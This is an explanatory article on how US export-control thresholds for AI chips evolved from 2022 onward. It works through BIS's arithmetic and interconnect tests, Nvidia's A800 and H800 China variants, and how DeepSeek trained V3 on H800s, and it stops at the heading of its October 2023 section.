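# How US export thresholds for AI chips changed from 2022 to 2025

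## What do the thresholds measure, and what follows when a chip exceeds one?

US export controls on AI chips use published thresholds for a chip's specifications to determine whether a company needs the government's permission to sell it abroad. The present rules date from October 2022 and aim mainly at China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the US Commerce Department, writes and administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS justified the first rule by China's use of advanced computing in weapons design, military planning and surveillance, but it wrote the test in engineering terms. When exporters asked what definition of AI the test was based on, Kendler (2022), BIS's assistant secretary for export administration, answered in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that the controls rest on a chip's technical parameters and do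 not depend on a definition of AI.

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for data-center AI chips, has repeatedly built versions of its chips for China that fell below the limits in force, and BIS has then changed the limits or the quantities they apply to.

### Licenses and the control list

BIS keeps a list of sensitive goods, software and technology called the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and states which items it covers, why BIS controls them and which destinations require a license. The entry for AI chips is ECCN 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods. BIS's rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022) created the entry and required licenses to export the chips it covers to China.

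An exporter must apply for a license to send a chip that fits the description to a listed destination, but fitting the description does not make the chip illegal to export. Under what BIS calls a foreign direct product rule, the license requirement also covers chips made in foreign factories. Without that rule the entry would have little effect, because Nvidia has its AI chips manufactured in Taiwan.

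eCFR's *Regional stability*, the government's online text of the regulation, lists the license requirements in paragraph (a) and the policies for judging applications in paragraph (b). Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant gives them reason to approve it. Kendler described officials as weighing an item's non-commercial uses, the risk that it ends up with the military, and whether China could get it elsewhere. Under case-by-case review, officials have no default answer. A presumption of approval applies to destinations that concern BIS less.

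The same chip can face different license reviews depending on its destination and the buyer's parent company. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, illustrated the October 2023 rules with Nvidia's H100. An application to send it to China would probably fail, one for the Saudi subsidiary of the French cloud company OVHcloud would probably succeed, and one for a German subsidiary of China's Tencent would probably get a case-by-case review. Some weaker chips qualify for a license exception, which is a standing permission with conditions. To ship Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming chip to China, the exporter had to apply to BIS at least 25 days in advance, while shipping it to Vietnam required no license.

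Companies are more likely to apply for a license when denial is not the default. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, under certain conditions. These exports still needed a license, but BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year.

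BIS can also require a license without changing the list, by informing a company in a private letter that it now needs one for named products or for products above stated limits. Exporters call these "is informed" letters, and they bind only the company that receives them. The public generally learns of them from the companies. At BIS's October 2022 briefing, a questioner pointed out that Nvidia and its main American rival, AMD, had announced such letters covering the A100, H100, MI250 and MI250X, while the manufacturers that build those chips into computers had received none. Kendler would not comment on whether the letters existed.

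### Arithmetic, memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth

An AI accelerator is a processor suited to the matrix multiplications that make up most of a neural network's computation. Three rates describe most of what matters about an accelerator under these rules. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains the hardware behind those rates.

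An AI chip does arithmetic in many small units, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Manufacturers count each multiply-and-add as two operations and report the chip's total in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), or TFLOPS when the numbers are in floating-point form, the computer's version of scientific notation. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the processor reads and writes its attached memory. In most data-center AI chips, this is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, not counting its attached memory.

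Whether a chip's calculation speed or its memory speed limits a job depends on the job's arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations it does per byte moved between memory and processor. A chip that can do 300 trillion operations per second and read 2 trillion bytes per second can do 150 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. On this chip, memory speed limits jobs with an intensity below 150, because the arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data, and calculation speed limits jobs with a higher intensity.

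Running a language model involves both situations. In the stage called prefill, the chip reads the prompt and can process all its tokens (words or pieces of words) together. With a 1,000-token prompt, the chip uses each weight it fetches in 1,000 multiplications and 1,000 additions, or 1,000 operations per byte. The arithmetic takes about 67 milliseconds and reading the weights takes 10, so arithmetic limits the speed of prefill.

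In decode, the chip produces the answer one token at a time, since each token depends on those before it. For every token, it must read all 20 billion bytes of weights, and it does only two operations with each weight, or one per byte. The reading still takes 10 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes less than 0.1 milliseconds. Doubling the chip's memory bandwidth would therefore roughly halve the time per token, while doubling its arithmetic speed would hardly change it.

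Operators reduce this problem by answering many users at once, so that each reading of the weights serves many answers. This helps only up to a point, because the chip also stores a working record of each conversation and must read each record separately. Decode is therefore often, but not always, limited by memory bandwidth.

Training processes large batches of text together, so its arithmetic intensity is high and a single chip is usually limited by its arithmetic speed. But large-scale training spreads the work over thousands of chips, which must combine their results at every step. If the links between chips are slow, the arithmetic units sit idle until data arrives. A regulator worried mainly about training would therefore look at arithmetic speed and interconnect bandwidth, as BIS did in 2022. Memory bandwidth matters more for serving a finished model to its users.

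Del Sozzo and colleagues found that in Nvidia's data-center chips from the mid-2000s to 2025, 16-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. As this gap widens, more workloads reach the memory limit before the arithmetic limit, so a cap on arithmetic alone restricts them less.

### How the rules score arithmetic

The number of operations a chip can do per second depends on the number format, so a plain cap on that figure would not work well. A chip can hold a number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8 or even 4. Shorter numbers need smaller multiplying circuits, and a typical accelerator does about twice as many operations per second each time the number of bits halves. AI models tolerate a fair amount of lost precision, so the higher speeds are useful in practice.

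In 2022 BIS scored chips by multiplying the bit length of an operation by the chip's TOPS at that length. A chip that does 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits scores 16 × 300 = 4,800, and one that does 600 TOPS at 8 bits also scores 8 × 600 = 4,800. BIS gives both as examples of chips exactly at its threshold. If a chip's formats give different scores, the highest counts. In October 2023 BIS defined the measure more strictly and named it total processing performance (TPP).

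The score is based only on a chip's speed with dense matrices. Since 2020, Nvidia's chips have been able to skip zeros in matrices that have at least two zeros in every four consecutive values. Datasheets often list the resulting speed, which is twice the dense speed. The extra operations are multiplications by zero that the chip never carries out, and a model normally has this pattern only if its developers have imposed it. A chip listed at 600 TFLOPS "with sparsity" at 16 bits has a dense speed of 300 TFLOPS and a score of 4,800. It is easy to use the sparse figure by mistake, which would give a score of 9,600.

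The score is also a theoretical maximum. BIS uses the highest rate the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, with every unit working at once. Real programs run slower, by an amount that depends partly on the other two rates.

### Joining limits with "and" or "or"

How BIS combines its limits matters as much as how high it sets them. If a rule requires a license only for chips that reach both of two limits, a designer can avoid the license by bringing either quantity below its limit, and can choose the one customers will miss less. The 2022 rule worked this way. It covered chips with both an arithmetic score of 4,800 or more and interconnect bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, so a chip with less bandwidth could have any score without needing a license under the rule.

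If a rule covers chips that reach A *or* B, a designer has to keep the chip below both limits to avoid it. BIS adopted this form in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A TPP of 4,800 was now enough to trigger the strictest control on a data-center chip, however slow its links. A TPP of only 1,600 was also enough if the chip packed enough arithmetic into each square millimeter of silicon. Because this second test requires both conditions, a designer can sometimes avoid it by spreading the same arithmetic over more silicon.

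The January 2026 limits define which chips get the milder review, rather than which chips to restrict. To qualify, a chip must be below both the TPP limit and the memory bandwidth limit, so reaching either one puts the application back under a presumption of denial.

The 2022 and 2023 thresholds did not limit a chip's memory bandwidth. The 2022 interconnect measure covered only traffic with "integrated circuits other than volatile memories", which excludes the chip's own working memory, and the 2023 rule added no test of memory bandwidth. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize the chip criteria used up to 2025 for leaving out memory size and bandwidth, which are particularly relevant to AI. Nvidia's H20, a chip for China that followed the 2023 rule, combined modest computing power with very high memory bandwidth.

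### The rules and letters by date

- August 2022: Nvidia and AMD receive letters requiring licenses to send their leading AI chips to China.
- October 7, 2022: BIS releases its first rule, which tests arithmetic together with interconnect bandwidth; entry 3A090 takes effect on October 21.
- October 17, 2023: BIS drops interconnect bandwidth and adds performance density (TPP divided by the applicable die area), effective November 17.
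- April 4, 2024: BIS corrects and clarifies the 2023 rules in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024).
- December 2024: BIS adds separate stacks of HBM to the entry, as 3A090.c.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, and a rule for chip foundries that uses transistor counts.
- April 2025: Nvidia learns by letter that the H20, and any chip matching its memory or interconnect bandwidth, needs a license for China.
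- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, as the law firm behind Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts.
- December 8, 2025: President Trump announces that the government will allow sales of the H200 to China for a 25% fee, according to a legal summary on JD Supra.
- January 15, 2026: BIS opens case-by-case review to chips below limits on TPP and memory bandwidth.
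- June 2026: BIS confirms that chip licensing follows companies with headquarters in China wherever they operate, a step covered in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).
- November 19, 2026: A rule on remote access to chips in data centers abroad, which BIS (2026) had announced four days earlier, takes effect and removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

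## How did the October 2022 rule combine arithmetic with interconnect bandwidth?

The public first learned of a two-part test from Nvidia, about five weeks before BIS published its rule. WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022) quotes Nvidia's late-August filing with the US securities regulator. On August 26, 2022, the government had told Nvidia that it needed a license, effective immediately, to export its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100 to China (including Hong Kong) or Russia. The requirement also covered servers containing those chips, the technology to support or develop them, and any future Nvidia chip that reached certain thresholds in "both peak performance and chip-to-chip I/O performance". Nvidia described these thresholds only as roughly equivalent to the A100 and gave no figures.

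The government said it was concerned that the Chinese or Russian military might use the chips or obtain them from other buyers. Nvidia had no customers in Russia, but its forecast for the quarter included about $400 million of Chinese sales that the license requirement might affect. It also warned that it might not finish the H100 on time. Taipei Times (2022) reported that within days the government let Nvidia keep using Chinese engineers and operations to complete the chip. Sales to China still needed a license. Nvidia said it was working with Chinese customers to fill their orders with "alternative products", and that it might seek licenses where those were not enough.

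The letter restricted a future chip only if it matched the A100 in both arithmetic performance and interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia could therefore sell China a chip with the A100's full arithmetic performance, provided its links to other chips were slower.

### The published test

In the rule of October 7, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) kept this structure, put numbers on it and applied it to every exporter. Under ECCN 3A090.a, a chip needed a license for China if it met both of these conditions:

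- It had an "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" of 600 GB/s or more, counted over all its inputs and outputs, to or from chips "other than volatile memories".
- It scored 4,800 or more in bits times TOPS, by any of four routes.

This reference calls the transfer rate interconnect bandwidth. "Bidirectional" means the exporter adds traffic in both directions, so a link that carries 300 GB/s each way counts as 600 GB/s. "Aggregate" means the exporter adds up all the chip's connections, including the one to the server's main processor. The condition also covered chips that "are programmable to have" the listed rate, so a software limit that a customer could remove would not have exempted a chip.

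The rule's exception for volatile memories left traffic between a chip and its own HBM out of the count. BIS did not explain this exception, but the practical reason is obvious. The A100 exchanges roughly 2,000 GB/s with its memory, so counting that traffic would have kept it over the 600 GB/s limit even with no links to other chips, and the condition would not have measured how well chips work together. The exception also let designers raise memory bandwidth without bringing a chip any closer to the threshold.

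The four arithmetic routes cover different kinds of circuit:

- **a.1** covers digital processors that execute instructions, such as the cores of a graphics chip.
- **a.2** covers digital arithmetic units that do not take part in executing such instructions, for example a fixed array of multipliers. BIS excluded units that already contribute to the a.1 score, so that the same multiplier would not count twice.
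- **a.3** covers analog and multi-level circuits, which represent a value by the strength of a signal or by one of several levels. These have no obvious bit length, so BIS multiplied their TOPS by 8. An analog chip therefore reached the threshold at 600 TOPS.
- **a.4** adds the other scores together. A chip with 2,400 from its programmable cores and 2,400 from analog units scored 4,800.

The first route was enough to cover Nvidia's and AMD's chips. BIS also listed processors that compute inside memory, circuits that compute with light, and "spiking" units that imitate nerve cells, probably to stop designers from avoiding the rule by changing the type of circuit. A chip classified elsewhere on the control list, such as under an encryption entry, still needed the same license if it met the thresholds in 3A090.

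The rule used the highest transfer rate and the highest arithmetic rate that the manufacturer claimed, so an exporter could classify most chips with a simple calculation from the datasheet.

### Working through the A100 and the H100

Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* (2023), a server maker's product guide, has the figures needed for the A100, because the A800 it describes differs from the A100 only in the speed of one link. Without sparsity, the chip does 156 TFLOPS in a format that takes up 32 bits, 312 TFLOPS at 16 bits, 624 TOPS at 8 bits and 1,248 TOPS at 4 bits. All four give the same score:

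156 × 32 = 312 × 16 = 624 × 8 = 1,248 × 4 = 4,992

The A100 was therefore 4% above the arithmetic threshold. Its NVLink connection, which links Nvidia chips to each other, runs at 600 GB/s, exactly the bandwidth threshold. The PCIe connection to the rest of the server adds 64 GB/s, for a total of 664 GB/s. The A100 met both conditions, so it needed a license.

At 64 bits, the precision many scientific simulations use, the A100 reaches only 19.5 TFLOPS, for a score of 1,248. BIS had named nuclear weapons design among its concerns, but the A100 crossed the threshold because of its performance in the shorter formats that suit AI. BIS had a separate control on supercomputers for 64-bit work.

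The H100 was well over both limits. Gwennap reported in *Nvidia Hopper Leaps Ahead* that the chip's maximum configuration tripled the A100's raw performance, which implies a score of about 15,000. Nvidia's final specification for that version, 989 TFLOPS at 16 bits, gives 15,824. The chip's NVLink bandwidth is 900 GB/s.

### Why 600 and 4,800?

BIS explained why it wanted to restrict advanced chips, but in the rule's preamble it gave no reason for choosing these two numbers.

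To explain the rule's general purpose, Kendler cited a recent statement by Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser. Sullivan had said that the United States would no longer settle for a relative advantage in foundational technologies such as advanced chips and would try to keep as large a lead as possible. BIS also pointed to China's progress towards exascale supercomputers and its announced aim of leading the world in AI by 2030.

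According to Kendler, BIS meant the thresholds to apply only to "the most advanced chips and supercomputers that exist today" and drew them narrowly to limit the effect on commerce. Requiring a chip to meet both the arithmetic and bandwidth conditions fits that aim. A gaming graphics card might score 10,000 in arithmetic, but it would have stayed outside 3A090 if its only connection was 64 GB/s of PCIe. BIS could plausibly expect a test of both rates to pick out the chips best suited to large-scale training.

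The thresholds most likely came from the A100. Its NVLink speed equals one threshold, its arithmetic score is just above the other, and Nvidia had already described the letter's thresholds as roughly equivalent to that chip. Kendler expressed the arithmetic threshold as 300 TOPS at 16 bits, which looks like the A100's 312 rounded down. If this is right, BIS set the thresholds just low enough to cover the best chip then on the market. BIS published no estimate of how much arithmetic or bandwidth a military project or a large AI model would need, so it gave no measure of how much harm a chip slightly below the thresholds could do.

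BIS also issued the rule without the usual public comment beforehand. It accepted comments until December 12, 2022, seven weeks after entry 3A090 took effect, and asked whether "a broader or different scope of control" was warranted for these chips.

### What counted as an operation?

Parts of the arithmetic measure were unclear. At BIS's October briefing, a questioner asked for a technical contact who could clarify the new definitions and "other terms that are presently undefined", but did not identify those terms. Kendler replied that questions about terms should be sent as comments on the rule and pointed to an email address in the preamble.

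The rule only partly defined "operation." BIS counted integer, floating-point, fixed-point and bitwise operations, including those that make up a larger matrix operation, but left some doubt about how to score them.

BIS defined the bit length of an operation as that of its longest input or output. This created a difficulty for AI chips, which commonly multiply short numbers but keep the running total in a longer format to stop rounding errors from building up. The A100, for example, can multiply 16-bit numbers and add the products in 32 bits. A literal reading of the definition makes this a 32-bit operation with a score of 32 × 312 = 9,984, twice the usual figure. With 8-bit inputs and a 32-bit total, the score is 32 × 624 = 19,968. BIS's own example of a chip at the threshold, with 600 TOPS at 8 bits, scores 4,800 only if the bit length of the total is ignored.

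The count of operations had a similar problem. For the basic arithmetic units in a.2, BIS said that a unit performs 2*N* − 1 operations whenever it updates an output from *N* inputs. A unit that multiplies four signals by four weights and adds the results does four multiplications and three additions, or seven operations, which matches the formula for *N* = 4. But BIS also said that each adjustable weight held in the unit counts as an input, so *N* is 8 and the formula gives 15 operations for the same work.

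Neither problem changed the result for Nvidia's best chips, the A100 and H100, which scored over 4,800 even on the most lenient reading. The problems mattered more to a designer who wanted to keep links of 600 GB/s or more and reduce arithmetic performance instead, since a chip that scored 4,700 on one reading could score 9,400 on another. BIS fixed the measure in October 2023 by basing the score on multiply-accumulates.

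### How the A800 fell outside the rule

Nvidia made the A800 by reducing the A100's interconnect bandwidth. According to Lenovo Press, the two chips differ only in NVLink speed, which is 400 GB/s on the A800 and 600 GB/s on the A100. Adding 64 GB/s for PCIe brings the A800's total to 464 GB/s, which is below the rule's 600 GB/s threshold, so its arithmetic score no longer mattered. Lenovo offered the A800 in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, where it did not offer the A100.

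| Chip | Bits times TOPS (threshold 4,800) | Interconnect bandwidth (threshold 600 GB/s) | License for China under 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 664 GB/s | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | Over 900 GB/s | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 464 GB/s | No |

The A800 also kept the A100's memory bandwidth of about 2,000 GB/s, which the rule did not count.

Nvidia's decision to slow the links by a third is a little surprising. On the ordinary reading of the arithmetic measure, it could have brought the A100 below the threshold by cutting its arithmetic by just 4%, from 312 TFLOPS to slightly under 300, without changing NVLink. The unclear definitions may have made that look risky, because a small cut would have worked only if BIS accepted the lowest way of scoring the chip. Nvidia may also have been considering the H100. Bringing that chip under 4,800 would have required cutting its arithmetic by about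 70%, whereas slowing its links would leave the arithmetic intact. Nvidia later sold a China-specific version of the H100, the H800. Both explanations are inferences from the numbers.

An Nvidia spokesperson told Data Center Knowledge that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and had gone into production in the third quarter (*Nvidia Skirts U.S. Export Controls to China with Alternative Chip*). "Clear" was a fair description of the bandwidth condition. Production had begun by the end of October 2022, whether the spokesperson meant the calendar year or Nvidia's financial year, so Nvidia had its replacement ready at about the time the entry took effect.

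### What still applied to the A800

A chip not covered by 3A090 could still fall into a lower tier. In the same rule, BIS added paragraph 3A991.p, which covers chips that are not listed elsewhere and have either 8 TOPS or more, or interconnect bandwidth of 150 GB/s or more. The exporter does not multiply TOPS by bit length for this test. The A800 met both conditions, with 624 TOPS at 8 bits and 464 GB/s.

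This tier had little effect on ordinary sales to China, because BIS placed 3A991.p under its anti-terrorism controls, which it applied to Iran, Syria and North Korea. Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, nonetheless included 3A991.p in a summary under a heading about entries that require a license for China. A Chinese buyer could still face other restrictions, such as those on companies on BIS's Entity List.

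The supercomputer control was potentially more important for large buyers. It required a license for chips and other items if the exporter knew they would go into a supercomputer in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a room 65 feet square with a 10-foot ceiling. Because this threshold applied to the whole system, the rule could cover a large, dense cluster of chips that individually needed no license. Roughly 5,100 A800s, at 19.5 teraflops each, would reach the 64-bit threshold.

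Nvidia reported in its *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results* that the restrictions had reduced its revenue, "with the decline largely offset by sales of alternative products into China". It did not give a separate figure for the A800, which its spokesperson had called "another" alternative to the A100, so the chip's share of those sales is unknown.

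## How much did the A800 and H800 lose by staying under the bandwidth limit?

The A800 and H800 kept the 16-bit arithmetic of the original chips but had slower links. The A800 lost a third of the A100's NVLink speed, and the H800 lost more than half of the H100's. Training speed probably fell much less than link speed. One American AI executive estimated that the H800 lost 10 to 30% of its training speed, and careful software could reduce that loss further.

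Nvidia could make these versions quickly because it did not have to design a new chip. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, told the House science committee that Nvidia "blew fuses" on A100s it had already made. Fuses are tiny connections in a chip that the maker can permanently break, normally to switch off defective parts. According to Allen, the government had assumed that a China-specific chip above one threshold and below the other would take several years to develop, as new chips usually do. The H800 followed in March 2023, and South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* named Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as users.

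### What Nvidia changed

| | A100 | A800 | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, dense (TFLOPS) | 312 | 312 | 989 | 989 |
| Memory size (GB) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 2,039 | 2,039 | 3,350 | 3,350 |
| NVLink, both directions (GB/s) | 600 | 400 | 900 | 400 |
| 64-bit arithmetic, maximum (TFLOPS) | 19.5 | 19.5 | 67 | Reduced |

The figures are for the versions mounted directly on a server's board. The A800 figures come from Lenovo Press, and most of the H100 figures come from the reseller Source Code. Source Code lists the H100's 16-bit speed with sparsity as 1,979 TFLOPS, which is twice the dense figure.

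The best source on the H800 is *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), in which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek describes the H800 cluster it used to train its V3 model. The paper lists only two changes from the H100, slower NVLink and slower 64-bit arithmetic, so the table assumes that the memory stayed the same. The paper also confirms the 16-bit figure, because it reports 432 TFLOPS as 43.7% of the chip's maximum, which makes the maximum 988 TFLOPS. If the H800 kept the H100's 128 GB/s PCIe connection, its total interconnect bandwidth was 528 GB/s, under the 600 GB/s limit.

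Lenovo's specifications contradict a report that Nvidia cut the A800's arithmetic speed by 30%. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Chinese A800 GPU's Performance Revealed* inferred that cut from a claim by the Chinese site MyDrivers that the A800 runs at 70% of the A100's speed. MyDrivers gave no test conditions, and the figure may be the ratio of the A800's NVLink speed (400 GB/s) to the A100's (600 GB/s).

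Zhao and colleagues attribute the H800's slower 64-bit arithmetic to "regulatory compliance" without naming the rule. The supercomputer control is a likely reason, because about 1,500 H100s would have reached its 64-bit limit. The test in 3A090 cannot be the reason, because it counts only a chip's highest score in any format. AI developers lost little from this cut, since they train in 16-bit and 8-bit formats. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia had already given 64-bit units lower priority in its data-center chips.

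### Where link speed enters training

Developers divide the training of a large model among chips in several ways at once, and some need much faster links than others.

With data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different text. At the end of every step, the groups add up the weight changes they have calculated, an operation called an all-reduce. They exchange a large amount of data, but only once per step.

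Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a run of consecutive layers. A chip passes on only the output of its last layer, so little data moves between chips. However, chips sit idle for part of each step, because the later ones have no work at the start and the earlier ones run out before the end.

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within each layer across several chips. Each chip calculates part of the result, and the chips must combine their parts several times per layer before they can continue, so slow links delay tensor parallelism more than other forms of parallelism. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that the exchange among eight chips takes about 0.2 milliseconds per layer over NVLink, and that tensor parallelism runs 10 to 30 times slower over PCIe alone. It advises against using tensor parallelism over PCIe alone with more than two chips.

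Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Developers place the experts on different chips, so each token's data has to travel to its experts and back in every such layer.

NVLink normally connects the eight chips within a server, and a slower network, often InfiniBand, connects the servers. Nvidia slowed only NVLink, so H800 buyers could use the same InfiniBand as H100 buyers. *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* (2021) calculates that an A100 must do about 480 operations for each byte it exchanges over NVLink to avoid waiting for the link, and about 5,800 for each byte over 200-gigabit InfiniBand. The same method gives about 1,000 for the H100's NVLink and 2,300 for the H800's. The H800 therefore needed more than twice as many operations per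 byte as the H100, but its NVLink was still far less restrictive than the slower network developers were already used to working around.

Slow transfers slow down the work only if the arithmetic units have to wait for them. Software can split the text into batches and calculate on one while it transfers data for another. If the transfer finishes before the calculation does, a faster link would save almost no time.

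### One layer at 400 and 900 GB/s

Suppose eight chips share each layer by tensor parallelism and process 4,096 tokens, and that the model represents each token by 7,168 numbers of 2 bytes each, the width of DeepSeek-V3. One set of results then takes up 4,096 × 7,168 × 2 bytes, or 58.7 megabytes. In the usual form of all-reduce among eight chips, each chip sends 1.75 times that amount, about 103 megabytes. Nvidia's NVLink figures count both directions, so an H800 can send at 200 GB/s and an H100 at 450 GB/s:

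- H800: 0.103 GB ÷ 200 GB/s = 0.51 milliseconds
- H100: 0.103 GB ÷ 450 GB/s = 0.23 milliseconds

Training a conventional layer requires about four of these exchanges, which take 2.1 milliseconds on the H800 and 0.9 on the H100. The layer has about 617 million weights, and training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so each chip must do 1.9 trillion operations. This takes 3.8 milliseconds on either chip at half its maximum speed.

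If the arithmetic units sit idle during every transfer, the layer takes 5.9 milliseconds on the H800 and 4.7 on the H100, a slowdown of 24%. If the software overlaps half of the transfer time with calculations, the slowdown is 13%. If it overlaps all of the transfer time, the two chips take the same time. These figures are only a guide because real links run below their rated speed, but they show how a 56% cut in link speed can cause a much smaller slowdown, or almost none.

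### Estimates of the slowdown

The most widely reported estimate is close to this. Naveen Rao, chief executive of the AI training company MosaicML, expected the H800's slower links to slow a system by 10 to 30%, according to a Reuters story carried by Taipei Times (2023). He thought developers could get around the limit with better algorithms and did not expect it to be a barrier "for a very long time". Rao's business was training models on limited hardware, so this was an informed guess, but it came without a stated model, cluster size or software.

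Other figures in the same story are less useful. An anonymous industry source used a hypothetical training run that cost $20 million instead of $10 million to argue that a company like Alibaba could afford it. Tencent estimated that H800 systems would cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days to four, but this compares the H800 with what Tencent had before, not with the H100.

*FLUX* (2024) tested software that overlaps communication with calculation by training GPT-3 175B and Llama-2 70B on 128 chips with eight-way tensor parallelism. The software sped up training over Megatron-LM by up to 10% on H800s and up to 5% on A100s with full-speed NVLink. The gains over a second baseline were 5% and 4%, respectively. On A100s with only PCIe, the gains over the two baselines reached 24% and 37%, respectively. With the older software, H800s evidently spent somewhat more time than A100s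 waiting for communication, but not a large part of the training time. The tests did not include the H100, and the gains reflect only the waiting that the new software removed.

Faster links can make a much larger difference in other systems. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) uses a model to project that H100s would train GPT-3 about twice as fast if the servers were connected by NVLink instead of InfiniBand. However, Nvidia did not slow the links between servers on the H800.

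### How DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-documented case of a large model trained on the restricted chips. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s. The full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. The main stage took 2.664 million of those hours and lasted less than two months. These figures exclude DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments, including the work of figuring out how to train on this hardware.

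According to Zhao and colleagues, the engineers avoided tensor parallelism in training because of the H800's limited NVLink bandwidth. To fit the model into memory without it, they stored some intermediate results in 8 bits and recalculated others when needed. They divided the layers into a 16-stage pipeline and spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers.

They also gave each server eight 400-gigabit InfiniBand cards, one per chip, which Zhao and colleagues present as compensation for the slower NVLink. But one card per chip was not unusual. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes Nvidia's Selene supercomputer, which had eight 200-gigabit cards for every eight A100s.

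DeepSeek then designed the model itself to reduce traffic. Each token goes to eight of a layer's 256 routed experts, which could otherwise be in eight different servers. The engineers restricted each token to experts in at most four servers. The software sends the token once to each of those servers over InfiniBand, and NVLink passes it to the right chips within the server. The engineers also halved the outgoing data by compressing it from 16 bits to 8. The results came back in 16 bits to preserve accuracy.

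The technical report gives the speeds in practice as 160 GB/s for NVLink and 50 GB/s for InfiniBand. In the time InfiniBand took to deliver a token to a server, NVLink could pass it to 3.2 experts there. V3 needed an average of only two per server, since it used eight experts in four servers. This suggests that InfiniBand, rather than the slowed NVLink, was the bottleneck in this exchange, and that a cluster of H100s with the same InfiniBand would have had the same problem.

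Even so, communication between servers took about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe, which feeds batches into the pipeline from both ends so that one batch's calculations run during another's transfers. According to the technical report, nearly all of the communication then overlapped with calculations. The method required two copies of the model's weights in memory and used 20 of each chip's 132 processor blocks, about 15%, to move data. H100s would also have needed some of their blocks for this, since the blocks handled the InfiniBand traffic as well.

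Each chip sustained 432 TFLOPS, or 43.7% of its 16-bit maximum. This percentage overstates how fully the chips were used, because DeepSeek did most of the matrix arithmetic in 8 bits, where the maximum is twice as high. Although it looks normal for a large training run, it is not comparable with the percentage for a 16-bit run on H100s.

DeepSeek did not train V3 on H100s for comparison, so it is unknown how much the H800's slower links lengthened the run. If they lengthened it by 10%, the low end of Rao's range, they added about 250,000 GPU-hours, worth $0.5 million at DeepSeek's assumed rent. If they lengthened it by 30%, the high end, they added about 640,000 hours, worth $1.3 million. A company that could afford 2,048 H800s could afford either amount. The engineers' time, and the model designs they ruled out because the links were too slow, are harder to put a price on.

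### Would larger clusters have suffered as little?

V3 is good evidence that skilled engineers could train a leading model of its time on about 2,000 H800s, but weaker evidence about larger runs. DeepSeek's network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that the company deployed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints", which they do not specify.

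DeepSeek argued in its technical report that DualPipe can keep hiding the transfers as the model grows, as long as the ratio of computation to communication stays constant. That ratio is hard to maintain. If developers add chips without giving each step more text to process, each chip has less to calculate while much of the communication remains. This happens even with full-speed links. When Nvidia and Microsoft went from 2,240 to 3,360 A100s in the Selene work and kept the amount of text per step fixed, the speed of each chip fell from 126 to 113 TFLOPS. A chip with slower NVLink has less room for such losses, especially if the model needs tensor parallelism.

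The bandwidth gap between chips that met the 2022 limit and Nvidia's best chips would also have widened with each generation. The H800's 400 GB/s is two-thirds of the A100's NVLink speed, 44% of the H100's and 22% of the 1,800 GB/s of the B200, Nvidia's next flagship. Nvidia told Reuters in 2023 that the rule required "an expanding gap between the two markets".

Fast links also became more valuable for running models. Zhao and colleagues calculated that V3 could produce at most 67 tokens per second for a user if its experts communicated over 400-gigabit InfiniBand, and about 1,200 on Nvidia's newer GB200 system, where NVLink connects 72 chips. Both figures are theoretical maximums, but a chip held to the 2022 threshold could not have offered links as fast as the GB200's. The gap never grew that large because BIS dropped the bandwidth limit in October 2023, before Nvidia launched the B200.

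## Why did the October 2023 rule replace interconnect bandwidth with performance density?

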